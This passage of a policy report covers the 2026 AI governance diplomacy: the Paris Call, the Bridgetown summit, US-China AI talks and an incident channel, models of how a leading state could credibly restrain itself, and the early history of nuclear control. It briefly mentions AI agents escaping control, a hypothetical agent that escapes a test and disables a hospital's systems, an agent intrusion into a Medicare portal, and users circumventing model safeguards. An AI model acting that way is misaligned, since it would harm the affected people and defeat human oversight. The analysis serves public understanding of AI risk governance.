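Critics, including the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), mainly object that nobody can enforce the Paris Call. CeSIA is an independent non-profit that coordinated the Global Call for AI Red Lines in 2025. Its *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006* had already called for binding commitments, defined risk thresholds, legally required disclosure, evaluations that don't depend on companies' goodwill, and international coordination so that no company would have to choose between caution and survival. The Paris Call sets no shared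 risk limits, and the Élysée's communiqué gave neither a timetable nor penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, did not object to the statement's content, but he told Global News that it would never work without regulators to follow it up, because voluntary standards hadn't worked before. The Canadian government has a financial interest in the industry, having just announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, one of the companies that signed. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questions how effective the commitments can be without the United States and China.

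Macron asked other governments and companies to promise better incident reporting a month after France's own parliament had again postponed a bill to require it. The cybersecurity bill, postponed in October, would require about 15,000 organisations to report incidents within 24 hours, and might cover AI developers. The EU's deadline for such a law had passed two years earlier, and the European Commission had taken France to court over the delay.

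These criticisms are fair, but the Call could become binding. In a video message two weeks later, Macron argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets, according to the news agency dpa-AFX. Google and Meta would then have to agree to independent evaluation or lose customers. France would need to persuade the EU to impose this condition, because companies sell into a single European market under common rules. The EU would then have to turn the broad principles into duties precise enough for a regulator to check.

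Shortly before the November summit in Barbados, Gill counted 17 countries and 10 developers as signatories, so 11 countries had joined in about two weeks. At the summit, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. It is unclear from either count whether Britain or Japan had joined by then.

### The Bridgetown summit

The UN and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety in the last full week of November. Ministers from Norway and Finland, AI executives and heads of safety institutes were due to attend, along with a senior American diplomat and several Chinese experts. The organisers kept military AI off the agenda and planned no negotiated outcome. The two hosts issued their own political appeal, which didn't need every delegation's agreement but didn't commit any other government.

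Guterres asked UN member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He said it should have "independent and credible" oversight, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. The framework would include common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. Countries would also get help putting these into practice.

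Gill said countries would keep their own systems and make them compatible under the framework, which would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres wanted comparable assessments, common terms and shared lessons from serious incidents. For example, if Singapore and Kenya both tested a model meant for hospitals using the same categories and scoring, Barbados could learn from both results without repeating the work. If the two countries defined a serious failure differently, Barbados couldn't tell whether the model did better in one than in the other.

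The countries that most need such help have little existing capacity. High-income countries have about 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six, Gill said. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that Guterres has proposed a fund to build up poorer countries' AI capacity, with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but that the closing appeal names no donors.

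Barbados' prime minister, Mia Mottley, made more specific demands. She said an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that companies selling models to her government should have to give it an off switch. European governments had feared in June that Washington could switch off their AI, but Mottley wanted her own government to have that power over the models it bought. An off switch would help if one of those models went wrong, but it wouldn't stop an agent from attacking the bank from a server in another country, so Barbados would still need a way to make the developer pay.

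Guterres did not ask for a pause. He told reporters that the aim was "not to stop innovation" but to make sure governments could keep up with the technology. In September he had asked for "responsible pacing" of the technology. Governments could keep up more easily if development slowed or if they acted faster, but the Bridgetown framework contains only measures to help them act faster.

A year is very little time for the UN. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, and shortly before the summit they extended those talks to 2028. A voluntary framework needs less agreement than a weapons ban, so it could move faster. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and his successor will have to persuade governments to finish it. Guterres said he would recommend that his successor pay particular attention to the control of AI.

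### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a binding convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law in May 2024. Canada signed it on 11 February 2025 during the Paris summit, joining 12 other early signatories, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Canada signs Council of Europe AI convention to address global risks*. Canada also endorsed the summit's voluntary statement.

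A country that signs the convention must also ratify it to be bound, which usually requires its parliament's approval. The convention takes effect after five ratifications. Members then have duties under international law, such as assessing the risks of AI systems and giving people a remedy if those systems violate their rights.

The convention also requires each member to consider whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights. Such a ban, for example on a police system that ranks citizens by their political views, would be a red line rather than a pause. A member can exempt activities that protect its national security, and the convention doesn't cover national defence.

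The convention would therefore do little about the dangers that led Macron and Guterres to hold their meetings. The Paris Call covers those dangers, including loss of control, but it is a promise without legal force. Governments probably find it easier to accept binding rules on discrimination or privacy, where they already have laws, than on frontier models, where a rule might make them lose a lead over a rival.

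### Whether summits produce only words

AISI, whose findings developers list in their own reports, is the best evidence that summits produce more than declarations. Britain had already set up a taskforce on frontier AI before Bletchley, so it might have created a testing institute anyway. The summit probably had more influence on other countries. For example, ISED's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* links the partnership between the two countries' institutes to the Bletchley Declaration.

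Summits also push governments to act by a set date, because having done nothing by then would be embarrassing. LeMagIT connects INESIA's launch with the publicity for the Paris summit. Such a deadline can prompt a government to announce an institute, but the institute needs money, staff and access to models to be useful. AISI had all three for most of its first three years. INESIA began as a federation of existing bodies and has yet to show that it can test the newest American models before release.

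A later government can also change what a summit helped create. CAISI, which the United States set up at the time of the Bletchley summit, had stopped publishing by November 2026. It still had staff who knew how to test models. A future administration could let them publish again, which would be much quicker than starting from nothing.

Summits have produced more practical results on testing than on restraint. The governments at these meetings have helped create bodies that can warn them that a model is dangerous, but none of the declarations gives those bodies the power to stop it. A government that gets an alarming test result still has to rely on its own laws or on the developer's cooperation.

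### Meetings in 2027

Switzerland is due to host the next summit in the series in Geneva in 2027. As host, it can decide whether to ask companies and governments if they have kept their promises from Seoul. Even a public table showing which companies had published a safety framework, and which had let independent experts test their latest model, would be more follow-up than companies faced in Paris.

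Britain holds the G20 presidency in the same year. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Macron's meeting that he would put AI at the forefront of the G20's discussions, and offered AISI's expertise. But the G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block a text. Both signed at Bletchley, where Britain mainly asked them to recognise the risks. If Burnham asks for independent tests before release, he will need both governments to accept foreign examination of their companies' models.

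## How Washington and Beijing have answered

Any restraint on frontier AI needs the consent of the United States and China, because their companies build nearly all the leading models. Both governments rejected a slowdown in September 2026, but that month they also agreed to hold talks about AI's risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. By November, Trump was willing to accept some rules.

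### Trump on slowing down

A few weeks before he hosted China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Washington in late September, Trump asked American AI companies not to slow down, so that the country would keep its lead over China, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Just before the summit he wrote that "super intelligence", his name for AI in general, would be a big topic, but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He added that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

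Trump accepts some government restrictions on AI. His administration cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models in June, and before the summit he said American authorities could step in when necessary, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). But the June order did not slow the development of new models.

On 29 September, four days after the summit, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so no court can enforce it. If an auditor found that a company had broken its own safety rules, the company would decide what to do unless the government stepped in. Other governments can't enforce the accord either, since only Trump and American companies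 signed it.

In September Trump had been reluctant to add any guardrails, but by November he had softened. At a press conference on 20 November he announced that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). He also told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". A pause would still have trouble meeting that condition. Testing a model before release costs a company little compared with its value, but a halt to training would threaten the revenue that investors expect from future models.

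Trump also objects to rules from international bodies. On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, he vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, had written in September that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Washington had also asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The administration therefore seems more likely to accept rules it negotiates with Beijing alone than an institution like the one Norway and Finland proposed.

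Some American politicians want to go much further. In late November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. She did so while sharing an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and one of the three people who proposed MAIM. Wang wrote that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than they are.

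### China's position

China's foreign ministry also rejected a slowdown in September, though Chinese leaders speak more readily than Trump about AI's dangers. At the White House that month, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". This is consistent with the ministry's position because, as with the Norwegian and Finnish Call, control doesn't imply a pause. In May the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, had said the two countries needed to promote AI's development and improve its governance, according to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website.

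Beijing may have another reason to refuse, since the American lead would remain if both countries stopped at once. This is an inference from China's position behind the United States, which could also lead Beijing to welcome a stop that applied only to the Americans.

China's main proposal is a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xi promoted at the APEC summit in South Korea in 2025. He said it could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", and Chinese officials suggested Shanghai as its headquarters, according to Liberal.gr's *Ο Σι Τζινπίνγκ θέλει η Κίνα να αποτελέσει «αντίβαρο»*. A ministry in a poorer country might well prefer this to the American approach, because it offers access to the technology as well as rules. As founder and host, China would also gain influence over those rules. The proposal would not require anyone to stop training larger models.

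Washington and Beijing both want to develop AI quickly, but they disagree about who should write the rules. Trump opposes an international regulator, while Xi wants one that China would help to lead.

### Talks since Geneva

The two governments recognised the need for official talks on AI in November 2023 and held the first ones in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Xu and Yang reported in *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation* (2024) that both governments called the meeting "constructive". Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

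Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes an American team under the National Security Council and the State Department, which treated the talks as a way to manage the risks of AI. China treated them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had once used climate talks. If Beijing values the talks mainly as a sign of good relations, it has less reason to continue them when relations are bad, which is when a misunderstanding about AI would be most dangerous.

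A Chinese press release of August 2024 pointed to a second round of talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024), but the round did not take place before President Biden left office. Biden and Xi did reach one understanding when they met in Peru in November 2024, affirming that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not a treaty and provided for no inspections. It was easy to agree to, since neither leader was likely to want a machine to make that decision, but it gave later negotiators wording both countries had accepted.

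Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to resume government talks on AI. Officials discussed AI alongside trade the weekend before the September summit. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. According to Arab48, the risks under discussion included AI agents that escape control and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

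### The American and Chinese texts

Each government published its own account of the September agreement. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports the foreign ministry's remark about the name.

| Point | American text, 25 September | Chinese text, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
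| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |

The texts differ only in the name. The White House claimed that Xi had accepted Trump's term, but the Chinese government kept using its own. This is harmless while the two sides only exchange views, but it could cause trouble in a later agreement. Trump's term includes ordinary chatbots, which the researchers' "superintelligence" excludes, so the two governments would have to settle which meaning they intended before they could agree to limit "SI".

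Both texts also leave out the same practical details. Stan notes that the White House did not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what notice each side would have to give. The White House document did not name the agencies that would run the channel either.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

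On 10 November, Bessent said that the meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue and that he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". On 16 November, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

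Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carries the text of the Chinese account, in which Xi asked both countries to communicate and coordinate more on AI's safety risks and to keep AI under human control. China also announced that both sides had pledged to cooperate more on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough, and at that point Washington had not published its own account.

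The most specific result was reported by Bessent, who told CNBC in a television interview on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. VOA notes that neither government put this in a written statement after the talks, so the public has only one participant's summary. That summary is inconsistent about which decisions are covered. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later of any "major military operation".

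If an AI-controlled drone picked out and destroyed a truck without human approval, that would violate the understanding if it covers any military decision, but not if it covers only major operations. The human's role is just as vague, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is also "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions people must make. Both countries also have reasons to give AI more autonomy. China's army has tried to use AI to decide faster than its opponents, and the American secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

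Trump and Xi probably discussed military AI, since Bessent attended the meeting and the Chinese account also mentions human control. But the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, though narrower, is better evidence of agreement, because both governments published it. The record up to late November shows an agreement to build an incident channel, but not that officials had tested it, used it or decided what would trigger a message. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

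### What an incident channel can do

A channel is most useful when one country might mistake an accident for an attack. For example, an American company's AI agent might escape during a test and shut down a Chinese hospital's computers, and Chinese investigators might trace the intrusion to American servers. If Washington called within hours, explained the error and said how to stop the agent, Beijing would have a reason not to retaliate. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that AI-related cyber incidents could easily look like deliberate escalation where great powers already distrust each other.

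Washington can only make that call if it knows what happened. The company has to notice the intrusion, report it to the American government and identify the model, and then officials have to decide whether it is serious enough to tell Beijing. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need its own system for making large AI companies report serious incidents. In the Australian case, OpenAI did not learn of the June intrusion into the Medicare portal until August. If the portal had been Chinese, Washington could not have warned Beijing before then, even with a perfect line between them.

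The threshold for a call is also hard to set. Triolo would count an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. The Medicare intrusion would qualify under Triolo's definition but probably not under Chan's. A low threshold could produce so many alerts that officials stopped reading them carefully, while a high one would let them miss early signs of a new kind of failure. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson would quickly send both leaders anything that affected nuclear command systems.

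A government that receives a message still has to decide whether to believe it, because an attacker could call a deliberate intrusion an accident. The sender could support its account with records of what the agent did and why, but those records might reveal how capable the model is or how to copy its methods. Triolo thinks the channel's survival would depend on how well it protects such information.

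Regular meetings could help, because officials who already know each other can judge a message faster. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing body that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss encounters at sea. They argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. Political disputes can still interrupt them, as when China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. The talks resumed in 2024.

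Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that both countries need agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and carry out what the leaders promise. Otherwise the leaders will have produced "a channel rather than a process". This is a particular problem for Washington because CAISI, the obvious agency for the job, had no permanent leader in November 2026.

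Neither government can learn from an incident channel what the other is building. If an American company trained a dangerous model and kept it under control, there would be no incident to report, however worried Beijing might be. The channel also doesn't slow AI development in either country. Chinese experts quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina accept this modest scope, and one calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* likewise suggests that technical experts start by sharing information and governments consider red lines and release restrictions only after they have rebuilt some trust.

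### How a leading state could reassure its rivals

Even if the channel worked perfectly, China would have to worry about what a more powerful United States might do on purpose. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how Washington could show that it would not use advanced AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it had a decisive strategic advantage. They think this could protect the United States, because a rival that feels safer has less reason to start a preventive war.

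American promises may prevent an attack without fully reassuring a rival. Take the weaker state from the earlier example of preventive war, which has 50 points, expects to keep 10 if its rival dominates it, and can secure 30 by attacking. Suppose it sees an 80 per cent chance that the American project will bring a decisive advantage, and a 75 per cent chance that Washington would use it. The chance of domination is then 60 per cent, so waiting is worth 26 points, and the state attacks. If American promises lowered its second estimate to 60 per cent, waiting would be worth 30.8 points, and the state would hold back even though it still thought Washington was more likely than not to abuse its power.

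An aggressive government would make the same promises as a restrained one until it was strong enough to break them. Patell and Guest therefore model ways to back up a promise with a cost. In the table, which uses invented numbers, dominating its rival is worth 100 to an aggressive leader, and the promise carries a cost of 120.

| Kind of cost | Example | Result if it keeps the promise | Result if it breaks the promise |
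|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Loss of reputation if it breaks a public promise | 0 | -20 |
| Sunk cost | Money it spends on a gesture now | -120 | -20 |
| Instalments | Payments it must make later whatever it does | -120 | -20 |
| Reducible cost | A deposit it gets back if it keeps the promise | 0 | -20 |

The aggressive leader keeps its promise only if breaking it brings an added penalty, as with tied hands or a deposit. Money that is gone either way doesn't affect the decision. The penalty must also be at least as large as the prize. If the penalty were 30 instead of 120, the leader would gain 70 by breaking its promise.

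Advanced AI makes a large enough penalty hard to arrange. A country that could overpower all others might not care much about its reputation abroad, and a deposit that looks enormous today could look small after years of AI-driven growth. A government's intentions can also change. Trump's views on guardrails shifted within two months in 2026, and a rival also has to consider what later presidents will want.

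### How credible each measure would be

Diplomacy is the easiest of the measures that Patell and Guest propose and the weakest on its own, because a government can give private assurances it doesn't mean. Repeated meetings give a rival some evidence of whether American aims are changing, but they work less well when officials contradict those assurances in public. The day after meeting Xi, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", and Bessent said of the race, "We must stay ahead."

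Washington could also ask American developers to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. A model that followed such a rule would refuse to help plan an attack on another state. But users often get around such rules, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable's safeguards in June. Anyone with a model's weights can also cheaply remove much of the training that makes it follow them, and the US government would presumably have the weights. China would have to check that the model it inspected was the one in use and that no secret model existed.

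Limits built into chips would be harder to remove. They could stop the chips from running AI with particular dangerous abilities, which in theory is more convincing than a promise because it removes the option. But developers of such mechanisms have estimated that the technology could take several years, and a model that can't design weapons directly could still speed up ordinary research that leads to them.

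Institutional rules need no new technology. The president could appoint officials with a record of caution about force, although they might act differently once they had overwhelming power. The Pentagon could stop using a legal waiver that restricts knowledge of its most secret weapons programmes to a few members of Congress. Congress could also require the president to consult it before a first strike, which would make launching one politically riskier. That requirement would have to be worded to cover AI-run attacks, which could be over in an hour without a soldier taking part. One earlier bill defined a significant conflict partly by whether it would last more than a week and involve members of the armed forces.

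A law is probably the most credible of these near-term measures, because Beijing can read it and see who voted for it. But Congress could repeal it, and presidents have often used force without asking Congress first. Patell and Guest hope that combining several measures will work. That would help if each had a different weakness, but a single president could ignore the diplomacy, order a model's rules removed and evade the law.

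Patell and Guest also explore bolder ideas, such as having the United States house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked another state, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The chips would serve as a deposit that the host never has to return, so Washington couldn't wait to get them back and then attack. Weapons could also have built-in limits, such as a missile that switches itself off when it crosses a rival's border. This is simpler than a weapon that fires only after an enemy attack, because the missile only needs to detect its location, but the limit would reassure a rival only if it covered most of the arsenal. Patell and Guest acknowledge that Washington is very unlikely to accept such measures today.

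### Promising to share the benefits

Governments could also agree before anyone wins the race that the winner will respect the others' sovereignty and share the gains. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if governments work on them beforehand. One reason is that events could move too fast for governments to negotiate a treaty. If events had moved ten times faster in the twentieth century, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, far less time than a treaty takes. Another reason is that a government has more to gain from insurance against losing when it doesn't yet know whether it will win.

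As in the preventive-war example, the winner could later break such a promise. If it had promised its rival 35 points, it would gain 25 by leaving the rival only 10.

A less generous promise is easier to keep. If the leader promised 31 points instead of 35, its rival would still prefer waiting to an attack worth 30, and the leader would gain 4 points less by breaking the promise. But the rival would attack if it had even slight doubts about the promise. The two would have to agree on a share large enough that the rival would wait despite some distrust, and small enough that the winner would keep handing it over.

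The leader could also share some of the benefits before it wins. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. A country with the chips on its own soil wouldn't have to rely entirely on a later American president to deliver them. This would reassure Germany or Japan more than China, which is not a democracy and is the target of American export controls meant to keep it from getting the best chips. To reassure Beijing in the same way, Washington would have to give up some of the lead it wants to protect.

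## How governments reacted to the American bomb and to nuclear tests

From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Britain, its closest ally, lost access to American research and built its own bomb. The United States offered to give up its lead under a plan for international control, but its rival, the Soviet Union, rejected the plan and also built a bomb. After fallout from an American test poisoned bystanders in 1954, India, which had no bomb, asked the nuclear powers to stop testing.

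### Britain loses its access

Britain began serious work on a bomb before the United States did. In July 1941 a government committee found that a uranium bomb was feasible, according to the British Academy's *Chronology*. A year later the minister responsible told Prime Minister Winston Churchill that the project had to move to America because it had become so large and expensive.

Churchill and President Franklin Roosevelt secretly agreed the terms at Quebec on 19 August 1943. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943), published by the Atomic Archive, barred each country from using the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. Scientists doing the same research would share everything, but the two governments would decide case by case what to share about large plants. *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023) notes that both governments kept to the consent clause for the rest of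 the war, so Britain formally authorised the bombing of Japan. No ally is known to have a comparable veto over the use of an American AI model.

The promises about peacetime were weaker. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments ended it. But the agreement was secret, and after Roosevelt died in April 1945 the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy, so the secretary of war had to ask London for a photocopy.

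In November 1945 the new leaders, President Harry Truman and Prime Minister Clement Attlee, joined Canada's prime minister, Mackenzie King, in signing a memorandum that called for "full and effective cooperation". A State Department paper, Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, records their dispute over this phrase. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own projects during the war and was now entitled to help with its reactors. Truman replied that he had meant basic science, not plant designs, and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed.

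In August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which prohibited sharing nuclear information even with allies. *What's the Context?* (2022), a post on the British government's History of Government blog, gives several reasons. The United States hoped to use its monopoly as leverage over the Soviet Union, and a spy scandal in Canada had just revealed that a British scientist was a Soviet agent. Britain was also the country most likely to build the next bomb, and American officials saw no advantage in helping it. A 1954 version of the law (reproduced by GovInfo) still barred most exchanges of secret data until the world had "effective and enforceable international safeguards". Britain's access therefore depended partly on whether the United States and the Soviet Union could agree on such safeguards.

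In October 1946 Britain's chancellor, Hugh Dalton, and its trade minister, Stafford Cripps, said that the country couldn't afford £30–40 million over five years for a uranium enrichment plant. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin supposedly answered that Britain had to have the bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it", though the quotation comes from an official's recollection on television in 1982. On 8 January 1947 Attlee and five ministers secretly authorised work on a bomb at a meeting that Dalton and Cripps did not attend. The minutes of that meeting record Bevin's views in more measured words.

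National pride probably mattered less than the quotation suggests. NATO did not exist yet, so Britain had no formal American guarantee, and ministers knew that the Soviet Union was interested in the bomb. A British Academy commentary finds almost no sign, at any stage, of the idea that a great nation should ultimately trust only itself.

Britain had uranium ore that the Americans needed. Under an interim deal of July 1946, the two countries split new ore equally, and it piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. Washington reopened talks in November 1947. In January 1948 Britain accepted an arrangement that replaced the Quebec Agreement, and so lost its say over the bomb's use. The United States took most of the ore from then on. Britain received information in nine agreed areas, though less than it wanted, because the McMahon Act limited what American officials could offer.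 The Dutch government could face the same difficulty if it tried to trade ASML's machines for access to AI models and Congress had forbidden the president to grant that access.

Britain tested its first atomic bomb off Australia on 3 October 1952, almost six years after deciding to build it. Four weeks later the United States tested a hydrogen bomb with twice the power of all the explosives used in the Second World War. Britain, which had caught up only with the American weapon of 1945, started again and exploded its first megaton weapon in November 1957.

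### How cooperation resumed

Congress changed the law in the summer of 1958, and on 3 July the United States and Britain signed an agreement to exchange detailed information about weapons, non-nuclear parts and some materials. Its preamble said that both had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons (United Nations, *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes*, 1959). President Dwight Eisenhower made the same finding about Britain (American Presidency Project). But the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament that American law still didn't permit the transfer of complete weapons (Hansard, *United Kingdom and USA Atomic Energy*).

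Britain seems to have regained access partly because it had built a bomb. A history in the online archive of ICAAD, a human rights organisation, reports that Canada, France, West Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Turkey received more restricted agreements within a year. None of the six had tested a bomb. But Eisenhower had already agreed to amend the McMahon Act on 24 October 1957, less than three weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik and two weeks before Britain's first successful megaton test. Soviet progress probably made the United States want more help from its allies, and Britain had the most to offer because of its own weapons programme.

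Cooperation made Britain dependent on the United States in a new way. Britain cancelled its Blue Streak rocket in 1960 and planned to buy the American Skybolt missile to carry its warheads. The United States cancelled Skybolt in December 1962, and Macmillan had to fly to the Bahamas to ask President John F. Kennedy for Polaris missiles instead. Edward Heath, a minister, told colleagues that the affair had exposed "the extent of our dependence on the United States". An ally that trains its own AI model could become similarly dependent if it runs the model on American chips.

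### Three plans for international control

While Britain was losing its access, the three leaders who had promised to cooperate also proposed international control of atomic energy. In their declaration of 15 November 1945 (Truman Library, 1945), they admitted that no country could keep a monopoly on the new weapons. They offered to share basic science with any country that would reciprocate, but withheld details of industrial uses until there were enforceable safeguards. They also asked for a United Nations commission that would work in stages, so that success at each stage would build trust for the next. The Soviet Union agreed in December, and the UN General Assembly authorised the commission in January 1946.

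The State Department then set up a committee under Dean Acheson, one of its senior officials, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the design of the bomb, headed its group of consultants. The consultants thought inspectors alone couldn't prevent cheating, because civil and military work used much the same materials and processes, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run all dangerous plants. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the authority would have spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have gained them all if the system collapsed.

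Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the UN. Baruch kept the proposed international authority but made the plan tougher on violators and more favorable to private business. In his speech, reproduced in the Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants could build a bomb within 12 months. He concluded that punishment had to be fast and that no great power should be able to veto it. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a very different plan.

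| Question | Acheson-Lilienthal report, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko Plan, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would run dangerous work? | An international authority, including all uranium mining and refining | An international authority, with more mining and refining left to private industry | Nobody, since countries would promise not to make bombs |
| When would American bombs go? | In phases, once the authority existed | After the controls and punishments were working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
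| What would happen to a violator? | Other countries would have plants of their own to fall back on | Swift punishment, with no veto | Punishment under its own national law, with the veto kept |

Baruch and Gromyko each wanted the other side to give something up first. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to allow a survey of its uranium at the start. The United States could have learned what the Soviets had, then abandoned the plan and kept its bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, said the Soviets had only two cards, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Under the Gromyko Plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before it could be sure that Moscow wasn't building any.

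Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates applauded Baruch's speech but privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". In October a scientific adviser told Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to reject any checking. Cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Molotov then suggested permanent international inspection, and Stalin approved it on 9 November. But the inspectors would have belonged to the Security Council system, in which Moscow had a veto.

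At the end of December 1946, the UN commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. OSTI's *International Control*, a history by the US Department of Energy, describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947, although token debate lasted into 1948. The United States and the Soviet Union had both kept working on weapons throughout the talks, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

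### Why the plans failed

Baruch's critics blamed his handling of the veto. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could act against it, or even go to war, whatever the Security Council decided. But Baruch had told the American public that the issue was essential, which left him little room to compromise. Truman had picked him largely because Congress liked him, and soon regretted it. If Baruch's handling of the veto was the main problem, a more skilful negotiator might have succeeded.

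The Soviet evidence makes that unlikely. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and he opposed foreign inspections on Soviet territory. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't give up his. Later events may have coloured Gromyko's memory, but his account fits the cables, in which Stalin and Molotov worked on a presentable alternative to the American plan while the bomb programme continued.

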